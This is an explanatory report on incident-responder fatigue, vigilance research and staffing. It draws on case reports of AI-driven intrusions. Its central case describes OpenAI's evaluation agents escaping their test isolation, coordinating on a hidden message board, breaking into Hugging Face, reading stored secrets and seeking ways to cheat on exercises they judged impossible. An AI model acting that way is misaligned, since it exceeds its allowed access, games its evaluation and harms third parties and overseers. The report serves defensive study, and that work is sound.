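# Human incident responders in days-long automated intrusions: evidence on fatigue, vigilance, staffing and AI support

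## What incident responders do and how fatigue can affect it

Incident responders detect break-ins to computer networks, find out how far they have gone, stop them and repair the damage. They usually depend on an operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's security data and passes on suspected intrusions. In a small company, the same few people may do both jobs.

For most of the field's history, attackers were people too, and had to eat and sleep. Since 2025, AI agents have chosen and carried out most of the steps in some break-ins, without a person directing each one. In this kind of automated intrusion, an agent can keep trying new routes through a network for days without slowing down, which human responders can't do.

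Research on attention, sleep and expertise offers some predictions about how well incident responders will perform during days-long intrusions, but most of it comes from radar rooms, hospitals and fire scenes. Whether it applies to incident responders depends on what they do from hour to hour.

### One intrusion, from alert to recovery

Suppose that at 2:10 on a Saturday morning, monitoring software at a mid-sized manufacturer raises an alert, a notice that some activity may be malicious. An account that normally runs the nightly backups has logged in to the server that schedules production. This may be harmless, since an engineer could have borrowed the account to fix something.

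The alert reaches an analyst on the night shift, who does the triage, the first judgement on whether to dismiss an alert, watch it or investigate. Software has already filtered the suspicious events, because there are far too many for people to read. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a preliminary review in which someone verifies that an incident has occurred, then estimates its severity and how urgently it needs a response. It advises against working through incidents in order of arrival, because no team has the staff for it.

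The analyst may work for an outside firm. Organisations often have such a firm monitor their networks off-hours, or do the first-line triage and escalate to internal staff, according to Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, an annual survey of security operations centres (SOCs) by the SANS Institute, a training organisation. An outside analyst sees many customers' networks and may recognise an attack that has already hit one of them. But the manufacturer's own staff would know better whether that backup account ever behaves oddly, a drawback of outsourcing that NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* pointed out in 2012.

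Our analyst can't explain the login and phones the on-call responder, who was asleep. The responder has to work out what happened in what order, which machines were affected and how the intruder got in. Nelson and colleagues count estimating an incident's magnitude among the hardest parts of the job. It means looking for traces on machines that nobody yet suspects, and that search is easy to cut short at four in the morning. If the responder skips it or does it superficially, the intruder can carry on elsewhere unobserved.

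By then the responder has found the same account active on three more servers and wants to begin containment, which means stopping the intruder's progress, for example by isolating a machine or revoking a credential. Security software can do some of this automatically, such as quarantining malware or moving an infected laptop to an isolated network. In our example the responder also has authority to disable the backup account. Taking the production server offline would halt the factory, and that decision may belong to the company's leadership, so somebody has to wake an executive. The outside firm probably can't make that decision either. In 2012 NIST observed that organisations were often unwilling to let a contractor disconnect even a web server.

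Responders may learn more about a break-in if they wait before shutting out an intruder who doesn't know that anyone is watching. Nelson and colleagues warn that deliberate delay is dangerous, because the attacker may compromise other systems in the meantime, and they want the idea discussed with the legal department beforehand. That may be difficult at night, when few companies have a lawyer on duty.

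Once the intruder's progress has stopped, the team deletes malware, closes breached accounts and fixes the weaknesses that let the intruder in. During recovery, system administrators check that backups are clean and restore machines from them, and the owners of each system confirm that it works. Press officers and lawyers deal with customers and regulators. Nelson and colleagues write that response and recovery usually took a day or two around the time of NIST's 2012 guide, but that recovery now often takes weeks or months. The people who first responded may still be working on the same incident the following month.

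### Who is awake

*SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reported that 79% of operations centres operate around the clock, and that the most common answer to how many people it takes to run one was ten full-time staff.

Staffing one position for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people on 40-hour contracts, before allowing for illness or holidays. Ten people could cover two positions if they did nothing but watch, but Crowley's ten also handle incident response, threat intelligence and engineering. In the early hours of the morning, there may well be only one person on duty, with a list of phone numbers to call for help.

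Packt's *SOC environment responsibilities*, part of a practitioners' handbook, lists the usual ways to cover the night as a larger team working shifts, an outside provider, an on-call roster or, for companies with offices around the world, having each office work its own daytime hours. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from a US non-profit research company, describes small businesses with no standing capability to detect or respond to incidents. There, our Saturday alert might wait until Monday, or might never be raised if the business had no software to do so.

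For responders, unlike the analysts who keep watch, "available 24/7" has typically meant reachable by phone. In the 2025 survey, 51% of respondents called response a fully integrated part of their operations centre, and 48% used internal staff who respond ad hoc when needed; respondents could choose both answers. Someone who responds ad hoc may take the call after a full day of other work. Over a weekend in July 2026, an AI-driven intruder spread through several internal clusters at the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the platform has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This lets responders start sooner but also interrupts their sleep more often.

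### Minutes, days and months

Three lines of research bear on the people in this story, and they concern different parts of the job.

Vigilance research studies people who watch for rare signals, and began with British radar operators in the Second World War. Its central finding is the vigilance decrement, a fall in detection as the watch goes on. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) reports that the decrement typically sets in within about 15 minutes. Researchers vary the event rate (how many items the watcher must inspect per minute) and the signal probability (the share of those items that are real signals).

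Alert fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response to alerts after exposure to many, most of them false or unimportant. Hospital staff know it well from bedside alarms. It comes from an analyst's past experience with the alerts, so even a well-rested analyst at the start of a shift can have it.

Research on recognition-primed decisions applies more to the responder than to the night analyst. The psychologist Gary Klein used the term for choices in which an experienced person matches a situation to a familiar pattern and mentally tests the first workable action instead of comparing options. A tired responder might misjudge the match or cut the test short, and an AI agent might behave in ways that fit no pattern the responder has learned.

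"Fatigue" can also refer to several kinds of decline, which happen on different time scales. Attention to a screen can fade within minutes. Over days, lost sleep accumulates, and a responder who started on Saturday and is still working on Monday night needs more than a short break to recover. Over months, overload wears people down even if they are sleeping well. Guidetti and colleagues cite research by Chappelle and colleagues (2013) on active-duty cyber defenders who worked 10.5 hours a day and 51 hours a week, with very little rest, and who showed clinically significant levels of stress and burnout. The hours alone may not explain those levels. NIST warned in 2012 that incident work and on-call duty are each stressful and that the combination easily becomes too much.

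These kinds of fatigue have different remedies. A short break may restore someone who has stared at a console for an hour, but it does little for someone who has been awake for thirty hours. A night's sleep may help that person, but it doesn't fix a system that produces hundreds of false alerts a day. An automated intrusion that lasts most of a week could strain the same small team in all three ways at once if the team was already overloaded when the intrusion began.

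### Hits, misses and how much proof an analyst wants

Psychologists use measures from signal detection theory to split performance into parts, because the claim that a tired analyst "performs worse" is too vague to test.

If an analyst triages 1,000 alerts and 20 of them come from real attacks, the signal probability is 2%. Investigating one of those 20 alerts is a hit, and dismissing one is a miss. Investigating a harmless alert is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of the 20 real alerts that the analyst investigates, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the 980 harmless alerts that the analyst investigates.

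The theory assumes that every alert gives the analyst some impression of how suspicious it is. Real attacks look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so mistakes are unavoidable. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, or how well the watcher tells signals from noise. The response criterion, written c, is how much evidence the watcher needs before responding. If both groups follow normal curves of equal width, then

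d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A criterion of zero favours neither answer. A positive one means that the analyst wants more proof before acting.

Here are three invented analysts who triage the same 1,000 alerts, with rounded figures:

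| Analyst | Hits | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 3 | 156 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 156 | 1 | 0.5 |

A and B are equally good at telling attacks from noise, but B misses more than three times as many attacks, only because B needs more proof before calling something an attack.

This does not necessarily make B careless. A opens 173 investigations to find 17 attacks, which takes almost 58 hours at twenty minutes each, while B's 32 investigations take under 11. An operations centre with two people on shift may not have time to investigate as many alerts as A does. B also classifies 968 of the 1,000 alerts correctly, compared with A's 841, so a manager who grades analysts by accuracy will prefer B.

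B and C miss the same number of attacks, but for different reasons. B could catch more by lowering the threshold for suspecting an attack, given time for the extra investigations. C is worse at telling attacks from harmless activity, so a lower threshold would produce too many false alarms. C may need rest or a better display. Researchers who study whether people miss more after hours of watching or weeks of false alerts therefore need to record false alarms as well as misses. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether people became less willing to suspect an attack, like B, or worse at recognizing one, like C.

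### What each kind of evidence can show

In a laboratory, the experimenter plants the signals and so knows about every miss. Researchers can therefore calculate both sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c), and random assignment to conditions can show what caused a change in them. However, laboratory tasks are less realistic than the job itself. Guidetti and colleagues found only three that were built to imitate the work of watching a cyber security console. In the earliest, each trial lasted 40 minutes, which the reviewers remark may have been a welcome break for participants used to 10.5-hour days.

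Observers in a real operations centre see how analysts handle real alerts over real shifts, including the shortcuts they take when the queue is long. But observers cannot count attacks that an analyst dismisses and nobody ever discovers, so they cannot calculate a hit rate. Field observation can therefore show, for example, that analysts close alerts faster late in a shift, but not whether they let more attacks through.

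Surveys cover far more workplaces, but they rely on what people report, which depends on who answers. In 2026, 59% of security leaders told Crowley that management pays close attention to hiring and keeping operations-centre staff, but only 32% of respondents to the main survey agreed. Only 69 leaders took part, according to the SANS Institute's summary of *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), and roughly 150 of the 444 people who took the main survey completed its more detailed second part. Companies that sell security software also sponsor such surveys, as Elastic did in 2025. These surveys are decent evidence that defenders feel short of skilled colleagues, but they can't measure how many attacks a short-handed team misses.

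A field trial assigns working teams, ideally at random, to different shift patterns or tools and compares the results. This is the best evidence available on whether a remedy works on the job, but it is hard to get because serious intrusions are too rare for most trials to use as a measure. Researchers have to measure something more frequent, such as the time taken to close an alert, or stage test attacks.

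Case reports describe real intrusions, sometimes minute by minute, and one good report is enough to prove that something can happen. But they can't show how the same intrusion would have gone with a rested team. Victims usually write these reports, and those who handled an intrusion badly have good reasons to publish less.

A direct test of how days of work against an AI agent affect responders would have to keep trained people on a simulated intrusion for that long, with an agent as the attacker and only some of the team rested. The three laboratory tasks in Guidetti and colleagues' review date from 2013 to 2016, years before any AI agent could have been the attacker.

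## Case reports of automated intrusions

Without such a test, the closest evidence comes from real break-ins. The best documented is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because the victim, the company whose agents did it and a team of outside investigators have all published accounts.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was measuring their hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the exercises or clues to how OpenAI scored them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents traded information on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Early press reports had described a single agent working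 over one weekend. The security news site Breached.Company later corrected that account in its own coverage.

### Four and a half days, and two and a half inside

The agents worked from a hijacked outside server, and Hugging Face recovered their logs from it. Schneier's (2026) *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* reproduces the company's summary, which dates the first recovered action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last to 14:14 on 13 July, 107 hours and 46 minutes later. The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and the hourly averages account for the partial first and last days.

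| Day | Actions | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | 175 |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 47 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 320 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 162 |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | 79 |
| Whole campaign | 17,613 | 163 |

On Saturday the agents took a new action every 11 seconds on average. The figures count entries in the attackers' own log, not alerts that anybody at Hugging Face had to judge. One alert might correspond to dozens of actions, and many actions caused no alert. The volume did add to the work of the people who investigated afterwards. At one minute per entry, reading the log once would take almost 294 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the events instead.

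The agents spent Thursday and Friday mostly outside Hugging Face's network, setting up their base and collecting leaked passwords. According to OpenAI's technical report, they first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday. The last recorded action came a little under 58 hours later, which fits the two and a half days inside Hugging Face given in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. An operations centre would need about seven consecutive eight-hour shifts to cover that period.

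The decisive part of the intrusion began at 16:07 UTC on Saturday, when an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI found that the agents had administrator access to several clusters less than 13 hours later. In Paris, those hours ran from about 6 p.m. on Saturday to about 7 a.m. on Sunday.

### Signals without a page

Several of Hugging Face's monitoring systems registered the intrusion while it was under way. According to noze, nothing connected their signals, and the alerts were not treated urgently enough. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports instead that the company's AI tools connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. According to Hugging Face's first disclosure, the same kind of correlation eventually flagged the compromise. Whichever version is right, the failure to raise the alarm lay largely in software, and fatigue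 cannot explain why responders missed any alerts they never received.

Even an attentive analyst might have struggled to detect and trace the attack. SANS describes the early reconnaissance as a series of low-confidence probes, each too weak to trigger escalation alone. The agents also encoded much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as writing that thousands of failed attempts created noise that made the successful route hard to pick out.

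That noise would have made it hard to work out where the agents had got to, but it should have made the attack easier to notice, since even failed break-in attempts are evidence of an attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July and wrote that it had detected it "earlier this week". Its security team cut the agents' network access on the Monday, so most of the human response probably began after the agents' busiest day. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes the agents rebuilding their access whenever defenders closed a path, but it isn't clear how long this went on. Hugging Face says its staff then worked around the clock to replace credentials, rebuild machines and separate real damage from decoys. According to SANS, the evidence was full of the agents' monologues and of test code that looked like malware. If fatigue affected anyone at Hugging Face, it is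 more likely to have done so during this clean-up than over the weekend.

### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI's responders had warnings weeks before anyone at Hugging Face did. By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory, the server that supplied them with software packages. Around that time, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on the server and getting online without permission.

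On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which something on the network was testing other machines for open connections. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff then advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

These responders noticed the signal and understood much of it. If they made a mistake, it was in judging what response it needed. Port sweeps are expected in a hacking test, so one coming from inside the test may have looked like normal activity, and familiar patterns of this sort can mislead experts. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its report gives no indication that the on-call staff were tired, but it also doesn't describe their workload, so readers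 can't judge whether they were.

The agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before that alert. They kept it for eight days, until their own traffic overloaded the server late on 4 July and it stopped working. On 5 July, responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the server offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, but they did not treat the message board as a separate threat. OpenAI writes that incident response leaders were unaware of the board and of what the agents' communication meant, although on-call staff had identified the board on 27 June.

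OpenAI resumed the evaluations on Tuesday 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on Wednesday, an agent reached the public internet again.

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented this. While the first message board existed, OpenAI was training the agents that drove the July intrusion, and those agents might have tried the same thing in a later run. But stopping it would have given responders a reason to look for the administrator account a week sooner, before an outage forced them to rebuild the server in a hurry.

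The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the agents was for unusual use of Artifactory's access rights. It came on Sunday 19 July at 12:03 UTC, just after five in the morning in San Francisco, where the company is based. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of one of OpenAI's machines.

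When OpenAI staff contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have some exposed credentials revoked, nobody at OpenAI yet knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The staff learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in its own response to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had cut the agents off a week earlier. OpenAI's clean-up continued until at least 29 July, when staff found and shut down a leftover version of the models involved.

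### Were the weekends to blame?

The 27 June alert, the 4 July outage, the 11 July peak of activity and the 19 July alert all fell on weekends, and 4 July was also a US public holiday. Thin weekend staffing is an obvious possible factor.

However, the agents worked every day of the week, and much also went wrong on weekdays. They took over Artifactory on a Friday. OpenAI restarted the evaluations on a Tuesday, and without anyone stopping them, the agents were back on the internet by Wednesday and collecting Hugging Face passwords on Friday. The weekend pattern stands out partly because a list of alerts and outages omits these weekdays.

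The timing of the peak also has a simpler explanation. Wijk and colleagues found that new batches of agents joined the message board on 10 and 11 July, and that hundreds turned to Hugging Face after one of them found a way in. People at OpenAI answered the alert on 27 June even though it was a weekend. At Hugging Face, if no page went out, a larger on-call team would not have responded that night either.

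The weekend may have contributed, since with more people at their desks, someone might still have noticed something odd without being paged. To find out, researchers would need the duty rosters and records of how the same teams handled comparable alerts midweek. Neither OpenAI's report nor Hugging Face's disclosure gives staffing figures for these days.

### Other intrusions, with people giving the orders

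No person directed the attack on Hugging Face, but in the other well-known cases a human attacker chose the victims and used AI to do most of the work.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed the first of these intrusions in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. The AI was unreliable in places and sometimes reported credentials that did not work. Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the operation and closing accounts. It did not name the victims, so outsiders can't check how their defenders coped or for how long.

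In a much longer campaign, a single operator used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets for about seven weeks, according to a wiki entry, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*. Such a breach would previously have required a team, according to the entry. With AI doing much of the work, one person could sustain the campaign for that long, though presumably with breaks for sleep.

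A ransomware attack on a company network, at the other extreme, took less than ten hours. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, the incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how a human attacker used AI agents to work on different layers of the company's defences. Unit 42 estimates that people would have needed around two weeks for the same intrusion. The agents used more than 50 known attack techniques, and eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) notes that the methods were not especially novel. Unit 42's account warrants some caution because the attacker described the AI tools during ransom negotiations, when an extortionist has good reason to exaggerate, and the two-week estimate comes from a company that sells defences.

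Attacks in general seem to be getting faster. Unit 42 reviewed more than 750 incidents from 2025, and BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* reports that attackers took 72 minutes to steal data, down from 285 the year before. Unit 42 treats AI as a major cause. Its review covers attackers who used AI for a single step, such as writing a phishing email, and others who may not have used it at all, so the drop doesn't measure what autonomous agents can do.

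### Hours or days

An intrusion of under ten hours can start after the day shift leaves and end before it returns. The outcome depends on whether software or the night analyst notices anything, how quickly the on-call responder wakes up and whether someone authorized to shut down systems answers the phone. It depends very little on the defenders' stamina. If the intruder needs only 72 minutes to steal the data, even a responder who is paged immediately may still be working out which machines are affected when the data is stolen.

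Detection can also fail against ordinary human attackers. In 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of an exercise in which its red team, people who attack networks to test them, used the same methods against two organisations at the same time. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that one security team caught the first malicious program and took affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. The other never responded because it missed the real alerts among thousands of false alarms, and the attackers read its email to check whether anyone had noticed them. The attackers took over the whole Windows domain at both organisations, despite the first team's fast isolation of a few machines.

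A longer intrusion gives defenders more chances to notice it. Unlike in a ten-hour intrusion, defenders who notice it must then sleep in turns and pass on what they know while the intruder tries another route. This can go on for days if they contain the intrusion only partly.

The July reports contain little evidence of how people hold up under that strain. OpenAI overlooked its agents for days and then began to stop them within hours of the last alert, while Hugging Face seems to have done most of its work after the busiest weekend. Neither company describes a team fighting the agents continuously for several days and nights. On present evidence, short intrusions look harder to handle, because a defender can lose before anyone is awake. Better detection could change this, because a team that catches an intruder on the first night but fails to evict it may have to keep fighting it for days.

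### What "non-tiring" means

An AI agent's pace can vary even though it doesn't need sleep and its attempts don't get worse from lack of rest. The July counts rose almost sevenfold from Friday to Saturday and then halved on Sunday.

The agents were also inefficient. Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's account, reported that most of their actions failed. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that duplicated each other's work, got into conflicts over shared tools and crashed their own runs in risky experiments.

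Each agent also had a limited computation budget and eventually stopped. Some agents persuaded others with little budget left to try experiments that might ruin those agents' chances of passing the test. Sometimes a reset returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its memory of recent work, but its notes on the message board survived. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified. The investigators don't know why. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply that Sunday, a day before the security team cut off access, so part of the relief did not come from the defenders' actions.

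The attack lasted longer than any single agent because new agents kept joining and could read earlier agents' findings on the board. OpenAI paid for all the agents, whereas a criminal would have to find the money and might give up on a difficult target sooner.

Stress and discouragement can also limit human attackers. In *The Tularosa Study* (2019), Ferguson-Walter and colleagues had more than 130 professional red-teamers attack a practice network over two days, with decoy machines in place for some of them. The researchers recorded physical signs of stress, such as heart rate, and used questionnaires to measure states such as frustration and self-doubt. These states matter to defenders because a discouraged attacker may give up on a method that was about to work, or stop for the night.

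OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on an exercise, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try methods outside the rules. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents concluded that their exercise was impossible and then looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be highly persistent, so other agents may quit earlier. Defenders would still be unwise to count on wearing down an automated intruder.

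### Ordinary weaknesses

Some security engineers do not think either side's stamina explains what happened in July. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it an operational failure that most mid-sized organisations would recognise. OpenAI had placed its agents in separate containers but let them all reach one shared server that was connected to the internet, many of them with the same password. Horatau considers this bad design and thinks the agents did what anyone should expect of a model trained to find gaps.

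noze points to three common misconfigurations at Hugging Face. A shared service account had full administrator rights because of an error made years earlier. A key for signing identity tokens was stored where a compromised program could read it, and a working key to the company's private network was in an environment that the agents had entered. According to Tech Trenches, Hugging Face judged that a capable human attacker could have found the same flaws.

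This explains the outcome better than defender fatigue or the agents' endurance does. The published reports describe alerts without urgency, a lenient decision about a test run and accounts with excessive permissions, all of which can occur without fatigue. The 700 agents probing for access all weekend would have got much less far if access had been properly restricted.

The argument has limits, because the agents also exploited several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which careful configuration might have contained but could not have removed. The faulty service account had also been there for years before hundreds of agents tried every route they could find. Hugging Face's timeline, as noze quotes it, ends on this point: "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders."

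The agents used that service account at 22:43 UTC on the Saturday to gain control of several clusters at once. If someone had corrected the account's rights on any working day in the preceding years, the agents would have had to find another way in that night, and Hugging Face's responders would have had more time to notice them.

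## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare attacks

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a test that reproduced the tedium of the job but few of its other features. A pointer moved round a blank clock face in equal steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Observers watched it for two hours and pressed a button whenever they saw a double jump.

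The double jumps were easy to see, but observers missed more of them as the watch went on. According to Guidetti and colleagues, detections in Mackworth's 1948 results fell by about 10% over the first half-hour and more slowly after that. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field by Klein and Feltmate (2025), reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or telling observers how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay closer attention made no difference.

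The clock worked the same way throughout, so the change was in the observers, and a phone call reversed at least part of it. Psychologists have argued ever since about what the change was.

### Four explanations for missed signals

According to the depletion account, continuously telling signals from noise is hard mental work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the observer can restore it. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, cite experiments in which detection fell further on harder tasks, as this account predicts. They note that its supporters rarely specify what the supply consists of.

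Other psychologists blame boredom, arguing that the task gives people too little to do and their minds drift. People do report more stray thoughts as a watch goes on, and they have sometimes performed better when researchers made the task more varied or added a second one. The analysts most at risk would be those with crowded screens if depletion is the problem, and those on quiet nights if boredom is.

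Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed in 2015 that the supply of attention stays constant but people gradually lose control over where it goes. In their view, minds wander by default, and keeping attention on a task takes effort that people slowly stop making. This could explain why detection falls on both hard and dull tasks. However, Hemmerich and colleagues point out that few experiments have tested the idea and it is vague about why control weakens.

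The fourth explanation is that observers become more cautious, so c rises while d′ stays the same. This doesn't require any failure of attention. Observers may begin the watch expecting too many signals, especially if they practised with many, and then respond less often as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this explanation.

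Klein and Feltmate think that each explanation is partly true and that several can apply at once. In an operations centre, each explanation would call for a different remedy. An overloaded analyst needs fewer items to inspect, a bored one needs more varied work, and one who has only grown cautious can lower their threshold for reporting an attack.

### Worse at seeing, or harder to convince?

In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more cautious about reporting signals during a watch but no worse at telling them from noise, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that this ability, called sensitivity (d′), fell. In 1979 Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such findings. In the studies he reviewed, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions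 from 42 later studies and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, including some with slow events.

Some of those losses may come from how they are calculated. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that false alarms should become more common if sensitivity falls and less common if observers grow cautious. But people in vigilance tasks raise so few false alarms that researchers often can't detect a change in either direction.

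Suppose an observer catches 84% of signals at the start of a watch and inspects 300 harmless items every half-hour, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm on each. If the observer then becomes more cautious and c rises by 0.5, the hit rate drops to 69% and the chance of a false alarm to about one in 6,000. But the researcher has most likely counted no false alarms in either half-hour and has to enter the same small number in place of zero for both. Sensitivity, d′, then appears to fall by 0.5, although the observer can tell signals from harmless items as well as before.

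Thomson and colleagues tested this in 2016 by giving participants more opportunities for false alarms. Participants watched a stream of words for four-legged animals, and for one group the stream also contained other animals as lures. When the researchers compared responses to targets and lures alone, the criterion had shifted but sensitivity had not. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree that this evidence is not enough to rule out real losses of sensitivity. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*, for example, reports a 40-minute vigil in which sensitivity (d′) fell from 3.88 in the first ten minutes to 3.22 in the last, while the criterion (c) rose from 0.22 to 0.43. Those averages imply that hits fell from about 96% to 88% while false alarms stayed at around 2%, whereas extra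 caution alone should have made false alarms rarer.

Observers may also briefly stop watching. To separate such lapses from caution, researchers vary the strength of the signals. A cautious observer misses faint signals but still catches obvious ones, while an observer who has stopped watching misses both. McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found that observers became less sensitive, more cautious and more prone to lapses over a watch. When other researchers applied it to a large set of existing data, lapses accounted for what had looked like a loss of sensitivity.

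In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked 200 people recruited online to imagine that they were watching a network for malicious activity. Every 1.5 seconds, the screen showed four new numbers, each representing the activity on one server. The numbers averaged 490 in normal conditions and 510 during an attack, but varied so much that the two conditions often looked alike. One screen in five showed an attack.

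Among the 180 participants analysed, the hit rate fell by only about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute watch, a drop that could easily be chance. Using a model, the researchers estimated that lapses rose from about 5% of screens to 7%. People also became slightly better at judging the numbers, which may have hidden the effect of the lapses.

The test lasted only twelve minutes, and an attack on every fifth screen is far from rare. The distinction between lapses in attention and lost sensitivity still matters in practice, because a clearer display won't help an analyst who isn't looking at it.

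### An Air Force experiment with 24 volunteers

In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) tested event rate and signal probability together on a simulated security console. They paid 24 volunteers from in and around Wright-Patterson Air Force Base $45 each to act as cyber defenders.

The screen showed two columns of six internet addresses, each with a port number. At every update, a new address appeared at the top of each column and the others moved down a row. Volunteers had to press the space bar within three seconds if a new address and its port exactly matched another entry in the same column. They trained for 15 minutes with spoken feedback, then watched for 40 minutes without a break or feedback.

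The display updated either 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5% or 20% of updates contained a match. The researchers randomly assigned six people to each of the four combinations. The table shows the share of matches that each group detected. The number of matches follows from the update rate and the probability of a match.

| Updates per minute | Updates with a signal | Signals per person in ten minutes | Minutes 0–10 | Minutes 10–20 | Minutes 20–30 | Minutes 30–40 |
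|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 4 | 88% | 96% | 96% | 75% |
| 8 | 20% | 16 | 96% | 92% | 89% | 80% |
| 16 | 5% | 8 | 60% | 60% | 58% | 44% |
| 16 | 20% | 32 | 77% | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| Average of the groups | | | 80% | 81% | 80% | 69% |

Over the whole watch, detection averaged 89% at the slow rate and 66% at the fast one. It averaged 83% with the more common signals and 72% with the rare ones. Doubling the pace lowered detection by about 22 percentage points, twice the drop between the first and last ten minutes.

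At the slow pace, people caught an average of 89% of signals, whether the signals were common or rare. At the fast pace, they caught 77% of common signals but only 56% of rare ones. This interaction between pace and rarity narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a real effect might well miss it with six people per group.

The decline over time is also based on few signals. In the group with slow updates and rare signals, six people saw four signals each in ten minutes, so the fall from 96% to 75% means they caught 18 of 24 signals instead of 23. The group with the most signals did not decline at all. Sawyer and colleagues suggest that their volunteers maintained their performance for half an hour because they thought the work was important, and then could no longer sustain the effort. They recommend 30-minute shifts for operators, but one ten-minute drop is weak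 evidence for that recommendation.

Fewer than 1% of responses were false alarms, and the researchers did not analyse them. They also did not count a match as detected if a volunteer noticed it after four seconds. The experiment therefore can't show whether tired volunteers had become worse at spotting matches, or only slower or more reluctant to report them.

The effect of pace is the best-supported result. In pilot tests, people could not do the task properly at 24 or more updates a minute, the rate at which researchers start to call a traditional vigilance task fast. Each update required them to compare two new addresses with ten others, so the number of updates understates the work. A real alert can take far longer to check than a line of digits.

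### Two tasks closer to the job

McIntire and colleagues published the first cyber vigilance experiment in 2013, also for the US Air Force. Their 20 participants were military and civilian cyber defenders, according to Guidetti and colleagues, and each completed four 40-minute sessions. They had to spot three suspicious address and port combinations they had memorised while watching a graph of network traffic for peaks above a red line. Detection declined over the session, and blinking and pupil size changed. The researchers hoped that a supervisor could use an eye tracker to see when someone needed relief.

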